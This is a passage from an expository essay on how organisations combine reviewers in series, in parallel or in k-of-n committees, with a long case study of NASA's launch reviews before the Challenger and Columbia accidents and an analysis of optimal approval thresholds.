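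Timing does affect the amount of work. Two reviewers who examine all 1,000 items at the same time do 2,000 reviews under either rule. Taking turns avoids some of these reviews, though each item may take longer.

Several signatures on a form can also mean either that several people checked the same thing or that each checked a different part. Sah and Stiglitz observe that a project often has to pass a technical assessment first, then a financial and economic one, and finally a strategic and political one. If a rejection at any stage stops the project, the stages are in series. But the formula pⁿ assumes that every reviewer judges the whole item, so it can greatly overstate the protection that specialists provide.

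Three reviewers in series with the usual error rates let through about 0.8 of the 100 bad items if each checks everything. If each instead checks a different third of the item, and every bad item has a single flaw, only one reviewer can find that flaw. That reviewer approves the item with probability 0.2. The other two see nothing wrong and each approve it with probability 0.9. The item passes with probability 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.162, so about 16 bad items get through instead of 0.8. The three still make 244 false rejections.

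Disagreements between specialists also mean something different from disagreements between reviewers who do the same job. When two engineers disagree about a bridge, at least one of them is wrong. But an engineer who approves the bridge and a lawyer who finds that the builder does not own the land may both be right, so letting either approval suffice would make no sense. The Saturn V computer combined the two kinds of arrangement. Its logic had seven modules with different jobs, and there were three copies of each module.

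### Four cases

The two questions give these answers for four procedures that are easy to misclassify:

| Action | If the reviewers disagree | If nobody acts | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missile crew sends a launch vote with two keys | No vote | No vote | Series |
| Either of two smoke alarms wakes a household | The household wakes | It sleeps on | Parallel |
| An author publishes a paper that several journals may consider | The paper appears | It does not appear | Parallel |
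| A city grants a permit unless an office objects in time | No permit | The permit is granted | Series |

The two members of a US missile crew act at the same time, but they are in series because either can stop the crew's launch vote. Both must turn their keys simultaneously to send that single vote, and a launch takes votes from two separate crews, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*. At Delta One, a Minuteman launch centre, the switches were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both, according to the National Park Service. This fits the two-person rule in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104* (2013), which is meant to prevent a lone individual from carrying out an incorrect or unauthorized act. The structure between crews is different. A single crew cannot launch a missile alone, but it also cannot prevent others from doing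 so, because several launch centres can override one that tries to inhibit an authorized launch.

A household with two smoke alarms wakes up if either one sounds. The alarms are therefore parallel if the action is raising the alarm, and in series if the action is staying in bed, which requires both to stay silent. Under both descriptions, a second alarm means fewer missed fires and more false alarms. The wiring can be misleading, because switches wired in series can still each raise the alarm alone. The electronics site All About Circuits describes alarm switches wired in parallel, any of which sounds a siren, and notes that a broken wire would silence its switch. Engineers can avoid this by using switches that stay closed until they detect trouble and wiring them in series, so that the siren sounds if any switch opens or any wire breaks.

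A paper that one journal rejects can still be published by another, so journals are in parallel even though the author submits to them one at a time. This is true whether or not the second journal knows about the rejection. The structure within each journal may be different. If the editor publishes only what both referees recommend, the referees are in series, and if the editor can disregard them, they are advisers. Authors who complain that peer review is full of vetoes may therefore be right, and so may critics who complain that any paper gets published somewhere.

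**The automatic permit.** The two offices are in series because one objection is enough to stop the permit, even though the applicant does not need anyone's approval. If they examine every application, they are as strict as two offices that must both sign. The procedure is more lenient when the deadline leaves some applications unexamined. If two offices with the usual error rates have time to examine only half of the applications each, chosen at random, 36 of the 100 bad ones get through. Two fully staffed offices in parallel would let through just as many, but they would reject 9 good applications, while the overworked offices reject 88. Hiring more staff would make this procedure stricter without any change to its rules. A default can also change while the chart and the list of signatures stay the same, as happened at NASA when engineers who doubted that a launch was safe had to prove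 it was unsafe.

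## NASA's launch reviews before Challenger and Columbia

Each stage of NASA's space shuttle launch reviews could formally stop a launch, which should have made false approvals rare. Yet NASA launched Challenger on 28 January 1986 after overnight cold had stiffened the rubber seals in its booster rockets, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later. On 1 February 2003, Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. Each accident killed all seven people on board. Because long public investigations followed, much more is known about who objected and how their objections were handled than for most failed reviews.

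### Launching when unsafe, waiting when safe

Political scientists had applied reliability theory to government agencies since 1969, when Martin Landau defended duplication in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. Many administrators wanted no two units in an agency to do the same job, but such an agency works only if every unit works. Landau replied with von Neumann's result that a system can be more reliable than its parts, and added that it takes "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability". *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?*, an Acquisition Talk blog post that quotes Landau, gives the example of a process with 100 steps that each work 99% of the time. The whole process works only 37% of the time, but an independent backup for every step would raise that to 99%.

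A backup of this kind prevents only failures to act when action is needed. A launch agency can also fail by acting when it should have waited. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) expanded Landau's work into a theory of both failures, which it calls type I and type II errors, and applied it to NASA before and after the accident. For a shuttle, the two failures are launching when it is unsafe (a false approval) and holding back when it is safe (a false rejection). A second safety office with the power to stop launches makes false approvals rarer and false rejections more common, so whether duplication makes NASA reliable depends on which failure one means.

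Heimann's later book, *Acceptable Risks*, compares NASA with the FDA. According to the publisher's description, such agencies face a political difficulty because their superiors tell them not to hold up valuable technology and also to prevent major accidents. With a fixed set of reviewers, changing the number of approvals required cannot reduce both false approvals and false rejections. In a review of the book, also titled *Acceptable Risks*, Desveaux (2001) suggests that political scientists had neglected reliability partly because they saw it as a matter for engineers.

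### Four levels of approval

NASA managed the shuttle at four levels. Level IV was the contractors, such as Morton Thiokol, which built the solid rocket motors. Level III was the project offices at NASA's centres, including the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which was responsible for the boosters. Level II was the programme office at the Johnson Space Center in Texas, run by Arnold Aldrich. Level I was Jesse Moore, the associate administrator for space flight in Washington. In the Flight Readiness Review before each flight, contractors certified that their hardware was ready, and each higher level then reviewed what the one below had passed. A refusal at any level could stop the launch, so the levels were in series.

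The people in this chain were able to refuse. *Analysis of NASA's Post-Challenger Response and Relationship to the Columbia Accident* (Gregory, Marcellino and Moyer, 2006) lists the delays to Challenger's last mission, which NASA had first planned for July 1985. From late December 1985, managers moved the launch from 22 January to the 23rd and then to the 26th because the previous mission was late, and put it off again because of a bad weather forecast. On the 27th, a problem with a hatch handle stopped the countdown. On the 28th, inspectors held it until more of the ice on the launch pad had melted. An objection about the weather or a handle was therefore likely to delay the launch.

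The fatal problem on Challenger was in a joint between two segments of a booster. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed the joint against hot gas. If either ring could hold the gas alone, the rings were in parallel and the joint had a backup. In 1982 NASA stopped counting on the second ring and listed the joint as Criticality 1, which meant that its failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. But most of the problem reports from Thiokol and Marshall went on using the code 1R, for parts with a backup. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that one tracking system still used the wrong code five weeks after the accident. *The Silent Safety Program*, a chapter of the commission's 1986 report, concludes that such errors made it impossible for key managers to make informed decisions.

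The same chapter describes how other warnings failed to reach the upper levels. Until 1983, Level III had to report all problems with flight-critical hardware to Level II. After a change that year, meant to streamline the system, it no longer had to report most safety problems or any trends. Marshall still wrote a monthly list of open problems, but in 1984 and 1985 it sent only one copy to Johnson, to an engineer in the flight control division. Nobody in Aldrich's office or Johnson's safety directorate was on the distribution list.

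Only one of the first nine shuttle flights had shown O-ring trouble in these joints, but more than half of the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth did. After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that hot gas had eroded the first O-ring of another booster joint by 0.171 inches, when they had expected 0.070 inches at most. Marshall responded by formally finding the problem serious enough to justify not launching, and placed this "launch constraint" on the next six flights. Its booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived the constraint for each one. The rules required Marshall to tell Level II about launch constraints, but the Rogers Commission found that neither Level II nor Level I heard of this one.

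The upper levels knew something about the O-rings. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of Marshall, reports that the centre's staff said they had studied the joints, judged them not hazardous and told their superiors so. Moore's testimony partly supports them. He recalled being told at a readiness review that July about the April erosion and the remedy, which was to test the seals at a higher pressure. But nobody told him that the higher pressure probably blew holes in the protective putty and gave the gas a path to the rings, or that all four nozzle joints already tested that way had eroded. He therefore had little reason to use his veto.

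### The teleconference

On the evening of 27 January, forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to fall to 22°F (−5.5°C). The forecast prompted a conference call among 34 people at three locations, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Thiokol's staff were in Utah, and NASA's were at Marshall and at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida.

Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, two Thiokol engineers, argued that cold rubber would be slower to seal the joint. Thiokol recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the estimated O-ring temperature on the coldest previous flight. Marshall's managers challenged the evidence because O-rings had also been damaged on a warm day. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

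Thiokol then asked for a private discussion, which lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and Thompson repeated their objections. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive present, told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives, including Lund, decided to recommend the launch, and one of them signed the new recommendation. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, had declined to sign and kept arguing for a delay. Marshall's managers did not tell Aldrich or Moore that Thiokol had first advised against the launch or that its engineers still opposed it.

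Hardy's remark implies that Thiokol had a veto under the disagreement test, which may be why Marshall's managers argued with the company's recommendation instead of overruling it. Thiokol's engineers had no veto within the company, because the executives decided when the two groups disagreed. The decisive disagreement therefore took place below the first formal veto, and Thiokol's final recommendation to the chain was to launch.

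Boisjoly later testified that the engineers had to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe, whereas reviews normally required proof that it was safe. They couldn't prove this because they had data from only a few cold flights, which showed that the danger was plausible but not at what temperature the joint would fail. Under the usual burden of proof, that uncertainty would have been a reason to delay the launch.

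### The missing safety office

No safety representative took part in the call because nobody had thought to invite one. The team that made the main decisions during the countdown also had no safety representative. After many hours of testimony, the Rogers Commission was surprised to realise that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff.

Before the Challenger accident, NASA had few safety staff working on the shuttle. The Chief Engineer at headquarters had overall responsibility for safety, reliability and quality, with a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on this work for the shuttle and another spent a tenth, which together made about a third of a full-time job. At Marshall, the safety workforce shrank while the number of flights grew. The head of that workforce reported to the director responsible for developing the shuttle hardware, and most of Kennedy's safety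 staff reported to the managers who prepared shuttles for flight. A separate panel on crew safety stopped meeting around 1980, and after a merger in 1981 the shuttle programme had no focal point for flight safety.

NASA had apparently decided that it needed less checking once the shuttle was "operational" instead of experimental. This would make sense if bad launches had become rare, because an extra veto is worth less when fewer items are bad. If 1% of the items in the running example were bad instead of 10%, the cost ratio needed to justify each additional veto would be eleven times higher. But two dozen safe flights were weak evidence that bad launches had become rare. A shuttle with a 1-in-25 chance of failing on each flight would complete its first 24 flights safely about 38% of the time. The record of O-ring damage was also getting worse.

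The Rogers Commission thought that an effective safety organisation could have prevented the Challenger accident. That is plausible but hard to establish, because Marshall's quality staff already had the O-ring data. Their director, Wiley Bunn, told the commission that the trend "just jumps off the page" once somebody assembles the figures. Nobody had done this, and more staff would have helped only if one of them had assembled the figures.

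NASA rebuilt its safety organisation after the Challenger accident. It created a new office whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator. In its report on the changes, NASA said its safety workforce would grow by about 24% in 1987 and 35% in 1988. Marshall and Kennedy moved their reliability and quality staff out of engineering, and each centre's safety director reported to the head of the centre. An astronaut, Bryan O'Connor, chaired a new flight safety panel. NASA also began to set up a confidential reporting system that would let employees and contractors take a concern to an independent agent if they got no response through the normal channels. This system would have given someone in Boisjoly's position a second way to raise a warning, though it would probably have been too slow to help the night before a launch.

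### Columbia

Insulating foam had come off the shuttle's external fuel tank on many flights. The piece that struck Columbia came from a ramp on the tank that shed foam on about a tenth of the flights for which there was visible evidence. Engineers had once treated any such debris as a violation of the design requirements, but over the years NASA came to regard it as a maintenance problem. Foam from the same ramp had hit a booster in October 2002. According to Spaceflight Now, managers discussed that strike at the readiness review for the next launch, but not in any detail at the review for Columbia, the launch after that.

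About 82 seconds after Columbia took off, a piece of foam the size of a suitcase hit the leading edge of its left wing. Cameras recorded the strike but could not show the damage. Engineers asked for pictures from military satellites, but managers turned them down. Vaughan writes in *NASA Revisited* that managers concluded without adequate data that the strike was a "turnaround" issue, meaning that technicians would have to repair some tiles after landing.

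The Columbia Accident Investigation Board identified three separate attempts to get pictures of the damage. The team assessing the damage sent its request through an engineering office instead of the mission's own chain of command, and managers thought the engineers wanted the pictures but the mission did not need them. The managers asked whether there was a mandatory requirement for the pictures. The engineers could not show that there was one, because they needed the pictures to find out how bad the damage was. In the board's view, NASA had asked the engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the normal rule was to prove that it was safe.

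Safety staff attended the meetings this time, but they accepted the analysis without challenging it. CAIB attributed much of this to funding. NASA's first reliability office had depended on the human spaceflight programme for funding in the early 1960s and was gone from the organisation charts by 1963. Forty years later, the shuttle programme again paid for most of the safety work done on it, and the safety offices could not do their own detailed analyses. In a meeting with programme engineers, a safety officer could either endorse the engineers' work or argue against people who nearly always knew more.

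After Columbia's launch, taking pictures of the wing to check for damage required managers' approval, so a veto could block a safety check rather than a launch. Series review made false rejections more likely, and here a false rejection meant failing to inspect a damaged shuttle. Unnecessary pictures would have taken some effort and perhaps caused some embarrassment, whereas the board concluded that discovering the damage early might have allowed another shuttle to rescue the crew. Because a missed inspection could do so much more harm than an unnecessary one, it would have made sense to let any one of several engineering teams order the pictures, while still requiring every level to approve a launch.

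### Why the vetoes stopped so little

Four independent reviewers in series with the usual error rates would let through, on average, only 0.2 of the 100 bad items in the running example. Two accidents in 113 flights do not refute this calculation, because nobody knows how many unsafe launches the reviews prevented. But the investigations show that the levels of NASA's review chain differed from the reviewers in the model.

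The upper levels mostly saw what the lower levels chose to report. Suppose that only the first of the four reviewers examines each item, and the other three read that reviewer's report, in which every approved item looks good. The first reviewer approves 20 of the 100 bad items. Each of the others then approves 90% of what arrives, whether it is good or bad, so about 15 bad items get through instead of 0.2. The chain still rejects 310 of the 900 good items, as many as before. It causes as much delay as four real reviews but provides little more protection than one. The delays to Challenger look rather like this. Everyone could see the weather, the hatch handle and the ice, any of which could stop a launch, but knowledge of the O-rings was concentrated at Thiokol and Marshall.

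The burden of proof also changed the reviewers' standard. Suppose four reviewers each see the evidence for themselves but object only when it looks worse than it does for 99% of good items. If the evidence follows the same bell curves as before, each reviewer approves 99% of good items and 58% of bad ones. Together they make about 35 false rejections and 11 false approvals, compared with 310 and 0.2 under the usual standard. All four must still approve an item, but about 70 times as many bad items get through.

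The reviewers also did not judge independently. Before Challenger's launch, every level of review relied on much the same Thiokol and Marshall analysis of the booster joint. During Columbia's flight, managers and engineers used the same estimates from a computer model designed for much smaller debris. In either case, adding another reviewer who relied on the same analysis would have done little to correct it.

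### Structure or habit?

The best evidence for a structural explanation, in the tradition of Landau and Heimann, comes from the night before the Challenger launch. Engineers who understood the joint objected clearly and in time. Their objection didn't stop the launch because it was only advice and because nobody passed it to the two levels above Marshall. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that Aldrich and Moore would have launched had they known all the facts. If so, a rule that sent engineers' dissent directly to Level II could have saved the crew, whatever the culture at Marshall.

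The sociologist Diane Vaughan instead attributed the decision to what she called the normalisation of deviance, which didn't require anyone to break a rule or knowingly risk the crew's lives. When O-rings first came back damaged, engineers analysed the damage, found a reason to consider it tolerable and recorded it as an acceptable risk. Later damage seemed less surprising, and when it was worse, they widened the range of what they accepted. PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarises the normalisation of deviance as a tendency to read warnings as consistent with the prevailing belief instead of as reasons to abandon it.

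Normalisation explains approvals that the review structure alone does not. Thiokol's engineers, including some who objected in January 1986, had helped to clear earlier flights with known erosion. Vaughan (1997), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, also describes how NASA specialists reviewed the joint before the first shuttle flight, after Thiokol had enlarged the O-rings. They believed that the design worked and that its safety margins were adequate, although some analysts later took their approval as an early sign that NASA put its schedule before safety. Another reviewer with a veto but the same training, data and experience of safe landings would probably have approved too. In the model, normalisation raises every reviewer's p2 at the same time.

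The events of launch morning are weak evidence against the structural account. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told Aldrich that it could not assure him that the launch was safe with so much ice on the pad. This concern did reach Level II. Aldrich consulted others, waited for more ice to melt and went ahead. The commission called the decision questionable and complained that NASA seemed to want the contractor to prove that it was not safe to launch. Rockwell had expressed itself ambiguously, and the ice did not cause the accident. Still, the decision makes it less certain that Aldrich would have stopped the launch over the O-rings if Marshall had told him that Thiokol had objected and then changed its mind.

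NASA strengthened its safety offices after Challenger, but the reforms had not lasted by the time of Columbia, so the second accident supports Vaughan less than it first appears to. *Success, Failure, and NASA Culture* (Johnson, 2013) describes NASA's swings between adding checks and cutting them to save money. *Repeated Failures in the Management of High Risk Technologies* (Heimann, 2005) likewise describes "cycles of failure" with political and organisational causes. One plausible cause is that the two errors become visible at different times. After an accident, everybody can see the false approval. During a run of safe flights, people see only the delays and the salaries of the safety staff, and each uneventful launch makes the checks look more wasteful. *The Perfect is the Enemy of the Best* (Bendor and Kumar, 2005) finds that an agency that adjusts its policy by experience will settle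 on the best balance between the two errors only if its way of adjusting meets a particular condition.

In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, Slater and Pomeroy (2024) object to singling out any one cause, including the normalisation of deviance, and instead map how decisions passed between NASA and its contractors. The two explanations fit together at one point. Normalisation made the O-rings seem an ordinary problem, so Marshall saw no need to report them as an extraordinary one, and the upper levels never had the chance to be surprised. An outside reviewer who saw the raw record could have challenged that judgement, but NASA's safety offices were short of both independence and data.

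### After Columbia

CAIB recommended an independent technical authority to control the shuttle's technical requirements and all waivers to them. Such an authority would have prevented a manager like Mulloy from imposing a constraint and then waiving it himself. The board also wanted headquarters to have direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff, with a budget the programme did not control. NASA set up technical authorities outside its programmes' chain of command and a formal procedure for taking dissent to higher levels.

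A flight in July 2006 tested the new arrangements. At the readiness review, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, who had chaired the flight safety panel in the 1980s, recommended against launching because foam on the tank might still come loose. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them, and the shuttle flew safely. O'Connor and Scolese did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The chief safety officer's role was still advisory, and the administrator made the decision. But this time the administrator had heard the objection directly from the people who held it, and their dissent was on the record before the launch.

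The burden of proof is harder to fix by reorganising the reviewers. NASA (2025) guidance for spaceflight programmes sets out a framework for "assuring" that risks to safety and mission success are acceptable, which puts the burden back on those who want to fly. Shuttle managers had a similar rule, but before both accidents engineers raised an objection and then found that the rule had changed.

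## How many reviewers, and how many must approve

All four levels of NASA's review chain had to approve a shuttle launch. Many organisations require only some of their reviewers to approve. A grant panel, for example, may fund any proposal that two of its three members support. Such rules lie between series and parallel review. In their 1988 paper, Sah and Stiglitz asked how many reviewers, n, an organisation should have and how many of them, k, should have to approve.

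In their committees, every member evaluates every item and only the number of approvals counts. If each member approves an item with probability p, independently of the others, the committee approves it with probability

h = Σ C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where the sum runs from j = k to j = n and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. Setting k = n gives the series formula, pⁿ, and setting k = 1 gives the parallel formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

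When two of three members must approve, h is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, because there are three ways for exactly two members to approve and one way for all three to approve. With the usual reviewers, h is 0.972 for a good item and 0.104 for a bad one. Of the 1,000 items, the committee falsely rejects about 25 and falsely approves about 10. It does better on both counts than a single reviewer, who falsely rejects 90 and falsely approves 20.

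### Why a middle threshold can reduce both errors

Requiring two of three reviewers to approve moves approval rates further from 50%. An item that a single reviewer would approve 60% of the time passes 65% of the time, and one with a 40% chance passes 35% of the time. One reviewer's mistake can't decide the outcome if the other two are right. In a chain of vetoes, by contrast, each added veto makes both good and bad items less likely to pass.

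Requiring approval from two of three reviewers reduces both errors only if each reviewer approves more than half of the good items and fewer than half of the bad ones. Suppose reviewers have become so used to warning signs that they each approve 95% of good items and 60% of bad ones. Two of three would then approve 65% of the bad items, which is worse than one reviewer. Requiring three of four would work better, because it reduces both errors when each reviewer approves more than about 77% of the good items and less than about 77% of the bad ones. For 900 good items and 100 bad ones, it would cut false approvals from 60 with one reviewer to 48, and false rejections from 45 to 13.

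With enough reviewers, a committee makes almost no mistakes as long as the required share of approvals, k/n, lies between p2 and p1. In the running example, requiring four of seven reviewers to approve leaves about 2 false rejections and 3 false approvals. Sah and Stiglitz point out that this accuracy comes from the number of evaluations, not from any special design. It also requires that reviewers, whether people or AI agents, make their mistakes independently.

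### The best threshold

To choose k, it helps to sort the items by how many approvals they receive. With three reviewers, the 1,000 items divide like this:

| Approvals | Good items | Bad items | Good items per bad item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 656 | 0.8 | 820 |
| 2 | 219 | 9.6 | 22.8 |
| 1 | 24 | 38 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 51 | 0.02 |

Approving the items in a table row does more good than harm if the row has more good items per bad item than the cost ratio. At a cost ratio of 5, the organisation should approve items with two or three approvals, so the best k is 2. That rule is best for any cost ratio from 0.63 to 22.8. Above 22.8, all three reviewers should have to approve, and above 820 the organisation should reject even the items that all three approve.

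Sah and Stiglitz give the general condition. They describe the pool of projects by a single number, β = (1 − a)z2/(a × z1), which is the loss from approving every bad project divided by the profit from approving every good one. When β is 1, approving everything would break even, and a larger β means a worse pool. In the running example, β is the cost ratio divided by 9. With q = p1/p2 and r = (1 − p1)/(1 − p2), the best k satisfies

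rⁿ⁻ᵏqᵏ > β > rⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹qᵏ⁻¹.

The left inequality means that items with exactly k approvals are worth approving, and the right inequality means that items with k − 1 approvals are not.

Requiring approval from two of three reviewers also does less harm than two reviewers in series at any cost ratio below 22.8. The third reviewer affects only the 194 items on which the other two disagree, and approves 146 good items and 6 bad ones among them. Above 22.8, three in series does less harm than either arrangement. Two in series is therefore never the best choice if reviews are free and three reviewers are available.

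Each of the three members decides the outcome only when the other two disagree, which happens for about a fifth of the items. Sah and Stiglitz suggest that this may help explain why people in apparently important positions feel powerless. More important decisions need approval from more people, so each person has less influence on the outcome.

### When majority rule is best

Majority rule is best if β is 1 and reviewers are as likely to reject a good item as to approve a bad one. A rejection is then as informative as an approval, so the two cancel out and the larger side should win. If p1 = 0.8 and p2 = 0.2, an approval multiplies the odds that an item is good by 4, and a rejection divides them by 4. With 900 good items and 100 bad ones, β is 1 at a cost ratio of 9, but with three reviewers, requiring two approvals is best at any cost ratio between 2.25 and 36.

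If β is above 1 and reviewers approve bad items more often than they reject good ones, the best threshold is at least a majority. If β is below 1 and reviewers reject good items more often than they approve bad ones, the best threshold is at most a majority. In mixed cases, such as lenient reviewers with an excellent pool, one has to calculate the threshold.

More approvals should be required when more of the items are bad. If 500 of the 1,000 items are bad, those with two approvals include only 2.5 good items for each bad one, instead of 22.8. If a false approval does as much harm as five false rejections, requiring two of three approvals would then do as much harm as 274 false rejections, while requiring all three would do only as much as 156. A bank whose loan applicants become riskier in a recession should therefore consider requiring another signature, even if its loan officers are as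 good as ever. This is hard on sound applicants, who face a stricter test because of the other people applying.

Improving the reviewers can raise or lower the best approval threshold. If their two error rates are equal, the best threshold moves towards a majority as they improve. At a cost ratio of 100, three reviewers who are each right 80% of the time should have to be unanimous. If they are each right 95% of the time, requiring only two approvals is better, because items with two approvals and one rejection then include 171 good ones for each bad one, compared with 36 at 80% accuracy.

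### Larger committees

As a committee grows, the number of approvals it requires, k, should grow too, but more slowly. If k stays the same when a member joins, the new member can change the outcome only for items that were one approval short, by approving them. If k rises by one, the new member can change the outcome only for items that previously had just enough approvals, by rejecting them. Never raising k would make the committee increasingly lenient, and raising it for every new member would make it increasingly strict, so the best k rises for some new members and not for others.

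At a cost ratio of 20, the best thresholds are:

| Reviewers | Best threshold | False rejections | False approvals | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90 | 20 | 490 |
| 2 | 2 | 171 | 4 | 251 |
| 3 | 2 | 25 | 10 | 233 |
| 4 | 3 | 47 | 2.7 | 101 |
| 5 | 4 | 73 | 0.7 | 87 |
| 6 | 4 | 14 | 1.7 | 48 |
| 7 | 5 | 23 | 0.5 | 32 |

In this example, k rises by about 0.58 per new member, on average over many additions. Sah and Stiglitz approximate k and n as continuous and find that the rate is one half when the two error rates are equal. It is higher when reviewers are more likely to approve a bad item than to reject a good one, as they are here. The quality of the pool affects the level of k but not the rate.

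Unanimity therefore stops being the best rule once a committee is large enough. Even at a cost ratio of 1,000, it is best only for committees of up to five of the usual reviewers. With six, five approvals should be enough. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* (2001) reaches a similar conclusion by measuring how well an optimal rule holds up as an organisation's size changes. It finds that organisations usually give up some performance by using pure hierarchies or polyarchies. An office that requires every new department head to sign off on projects may have started with a sensible rule and kept it after the group grew too large for it.

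### The cost of reviewing

All these comparisons leave out the work of reviewing. A committee whose members all evaluate every item needs n reviews per item, so two of three takes 3,000 reviews for the 1,000 items, while two in series takes 1,830. If each review counts a tenth as much as a false rejection, the 1,170 extra reviews count as much as 117 false rejections. At a cost ratio of 20, two of three does only 18 units less harm than two in series, so two in series is the better choice once reviews are counted.

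A committee can avoid most of the extra work by calling in the third member only when the first two disagree. This reduces the number of reviews to 2,194 without changing any decisions. When the cost of reviews is included, this committee does less harm than two reviewers in series up to a cost ratio of about 17. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a version in which a person and a machine decide independently and a second person breaks ties. On six datasets, for tasks such as skin cancer diagnosis and geopolitical forecasting, it needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions than a three-person majority vote and was up to 10 percentage points more accurate.

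For a chain in which each review costs e, Sah and Stiglitz derive the best number of levels:

n = ln(βₕ × ln p2/ln p1)/ln(p1/p2).

Here βₕ is β adjusted for the cost of reviews:

βₕ = (1 − a)[z2 − e/(1 − p2)]/(a[z1 + e/(1 − p1)]).

The term e/(1 − p1) is the average cost of reviewing a good item if an unlimited series of reviewers examined it one after another until one rejected it.

With a cost ratio of 20 (z1 = 1, z2 = 20) and e = 0.1, an endless chain would review a good item ten times on average, at a total cost of 1, so the second bracket is 2. The first is 19.875, which makes βₕ about 1.10 and n about 1.9. The number of levels must be whole, so we compare the nearest whole numbers. Total harm, including the cost of reviews, is 590 with one level, 434 with two and 516 with three, so two is best. At a cost ratio of 100, the formula gives 2.95 and the best number is three.

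When committee members become more expensive, the best committee has fewer members and requires fewer approvals, but the number of required approvals falls by less than the number of members. So an organisation that shrinks a committee to save money should usually require a larger share of the remaining members to approve.

### Delay

Reviewing one after another also takes longer. Sah and Stiglitz say delay matters because profits that arrive later are worth less and because a competitor may act first, as in a race for a patent. If delay matters only for approved items and every review takes equally long, a committee whose members work simultaneously is the fastest arrangement and a chain is the slowest.

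Parallel review with two firms is nearly as fast as a committee. Of the 891 good items it approves, 810 need only one review, so the average is 1.09. When two reviewers work in series, every approved item has to wait for both. The difference grows as reviewers are added. In the running example, parallel review never needs more than 1.5 reviews per item on average, however many firms there are, while an endless series would need about 9. Sah and Stiglitz conclude that polyarchies may have an advantage where it is worth having many reviewers.

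Committees lose some of their speed if members have to explain their views to one another. If each of ten members needs ten minutes to explain, a meeting takes 100 minutes, and explaining to each colleague separately takes 900 minutes in total. In the model, members communicate only a yes or a no, which avoids this delay.

### Mixed structures

An organisation can also build committees out of chains, or chains out of committees. A simple committee is a special case of a more complex one, so for any given pool of projects, the best complex structure must do at least as well as the best simple one. Sah and Stiglitz noticed that this makes it puzzling why simple organisations exist.

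The two pairs of reviewers from the running example, in which the second pair reviews whatever the first rejects, show how much a mixed structure can gain. At a cost ratio of 20, with each review costing a tenth of a false rejection, the totals are:

| Arrangement | False rejections | False approvals | Reviews | Total harm, including reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90 | 20 | 1,000 | 590 |
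| Two in series | 171 | 4 | 1,830 | 434 |
| Two of three, all at once | 25 | 10 | 3,000 | 533 |
| Two of three, with a tie-breaker | 25 | 10 | 2,194 | 453 |
| Two pairs | 32 | 8 | 2,270 | 416 |

In *Design of Decision-Making Organizations*, Christensen and Knudsen (2010) analyse the full range of structures between hierarchies and polyarchies. They prove how to build the most reliable structure from a given number of people and apply their method to a bank. Berger and colleagues note that intermediate structures can achieve combinations of error rates that pure hierarchies and polyarchies can't, but they require more people to look at each item.

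It also matters where an extra reviewer is placed, a question addressed in *How Decisions Can Be Organized*, a guide for managers. Suppose the organisation with two pairs hires a fifth reviewer. If the newcomer can veto anything either pair approves, total harm rises from 416 to 465, because the newcomer mostly reviews good items and rejects a tenth of them. If the newcomer instead joins the second pair, so that items rejected by the first pair need three approvals to get back in, total harm falls to 383. Another opinion is most useful there because the second pair sees 171 good items and 96 bad ones.

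Sah and Stiglitz suggest that simple organisations are common because they may cope better with change. The two pairs did slightly better than two reviewers in series on the original pool, but if half of the 1,000 items were bad, the pairs would do 1,033 units of harm, including the cost of reviews, compared with 650 for two in series. This shows the risk of fitting a structure too closely to one pool. It doesn't prove that simple structures are sturdier in general, since simple parallel review would also do worse with the new pool. Simple rules are also easier to explain to the people who follow them.

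### Evidence from mutual funds

Csaszar's study of 609 mutual funds shows how much these rules may matter in practice. Of these funds, 324 had one manager, 233 had several managers who all had to agree, and 52 had several who could each buy stocks alone. Fewer than 1% of the funds he classified required more than one manager, but not all, to agree. He left those out, so the study can't test majority rule.

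Funds whose managers could buy alone bought 26 stocks a quarter on average, compared with 16 at funds that required agreement. To compare their mistakes, Csaszar simulated 100,000 portfolios for each fund, with the same number of stocks drawn at random from those the fund might have bought. He then measured how many standard deviations each fund's errors were from the simulated average:

| Structure | False rejections | False approvals |
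|---|---|---|
| Any manager can buy | −0.28 | +0.28 |
| One manager | −0.17 | +0.15 |
| All managers must agree | −0.12 | +0.10 |

Single managers fall in between, as the model predicts, although the difference between them and managers who had to agree could be due to chance. The two scores roughly cancel out for each structure, so none of the three did better overall than picking stocks at random. The effects are also small. Structure and Csaszar's control variables together explain less than 3% of the variation in either error.

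Some of the differences may have causes other than the voting rule. Funds whose managers could buy alone often divided the money between them, and one fund had three firms choose ten stocks each. Three people with separate budgets may buy more stocks than three people with a shared budget, even if they are no more lenient. The error scores adjust for the number of stocks, but the same pattern would appear if independent managers preferred volatile stocks, which produce bigger gains and bigger losses. Csaszar controls for how strongly each fund moves with the market, but individual stocks can be volatile for other reasons.

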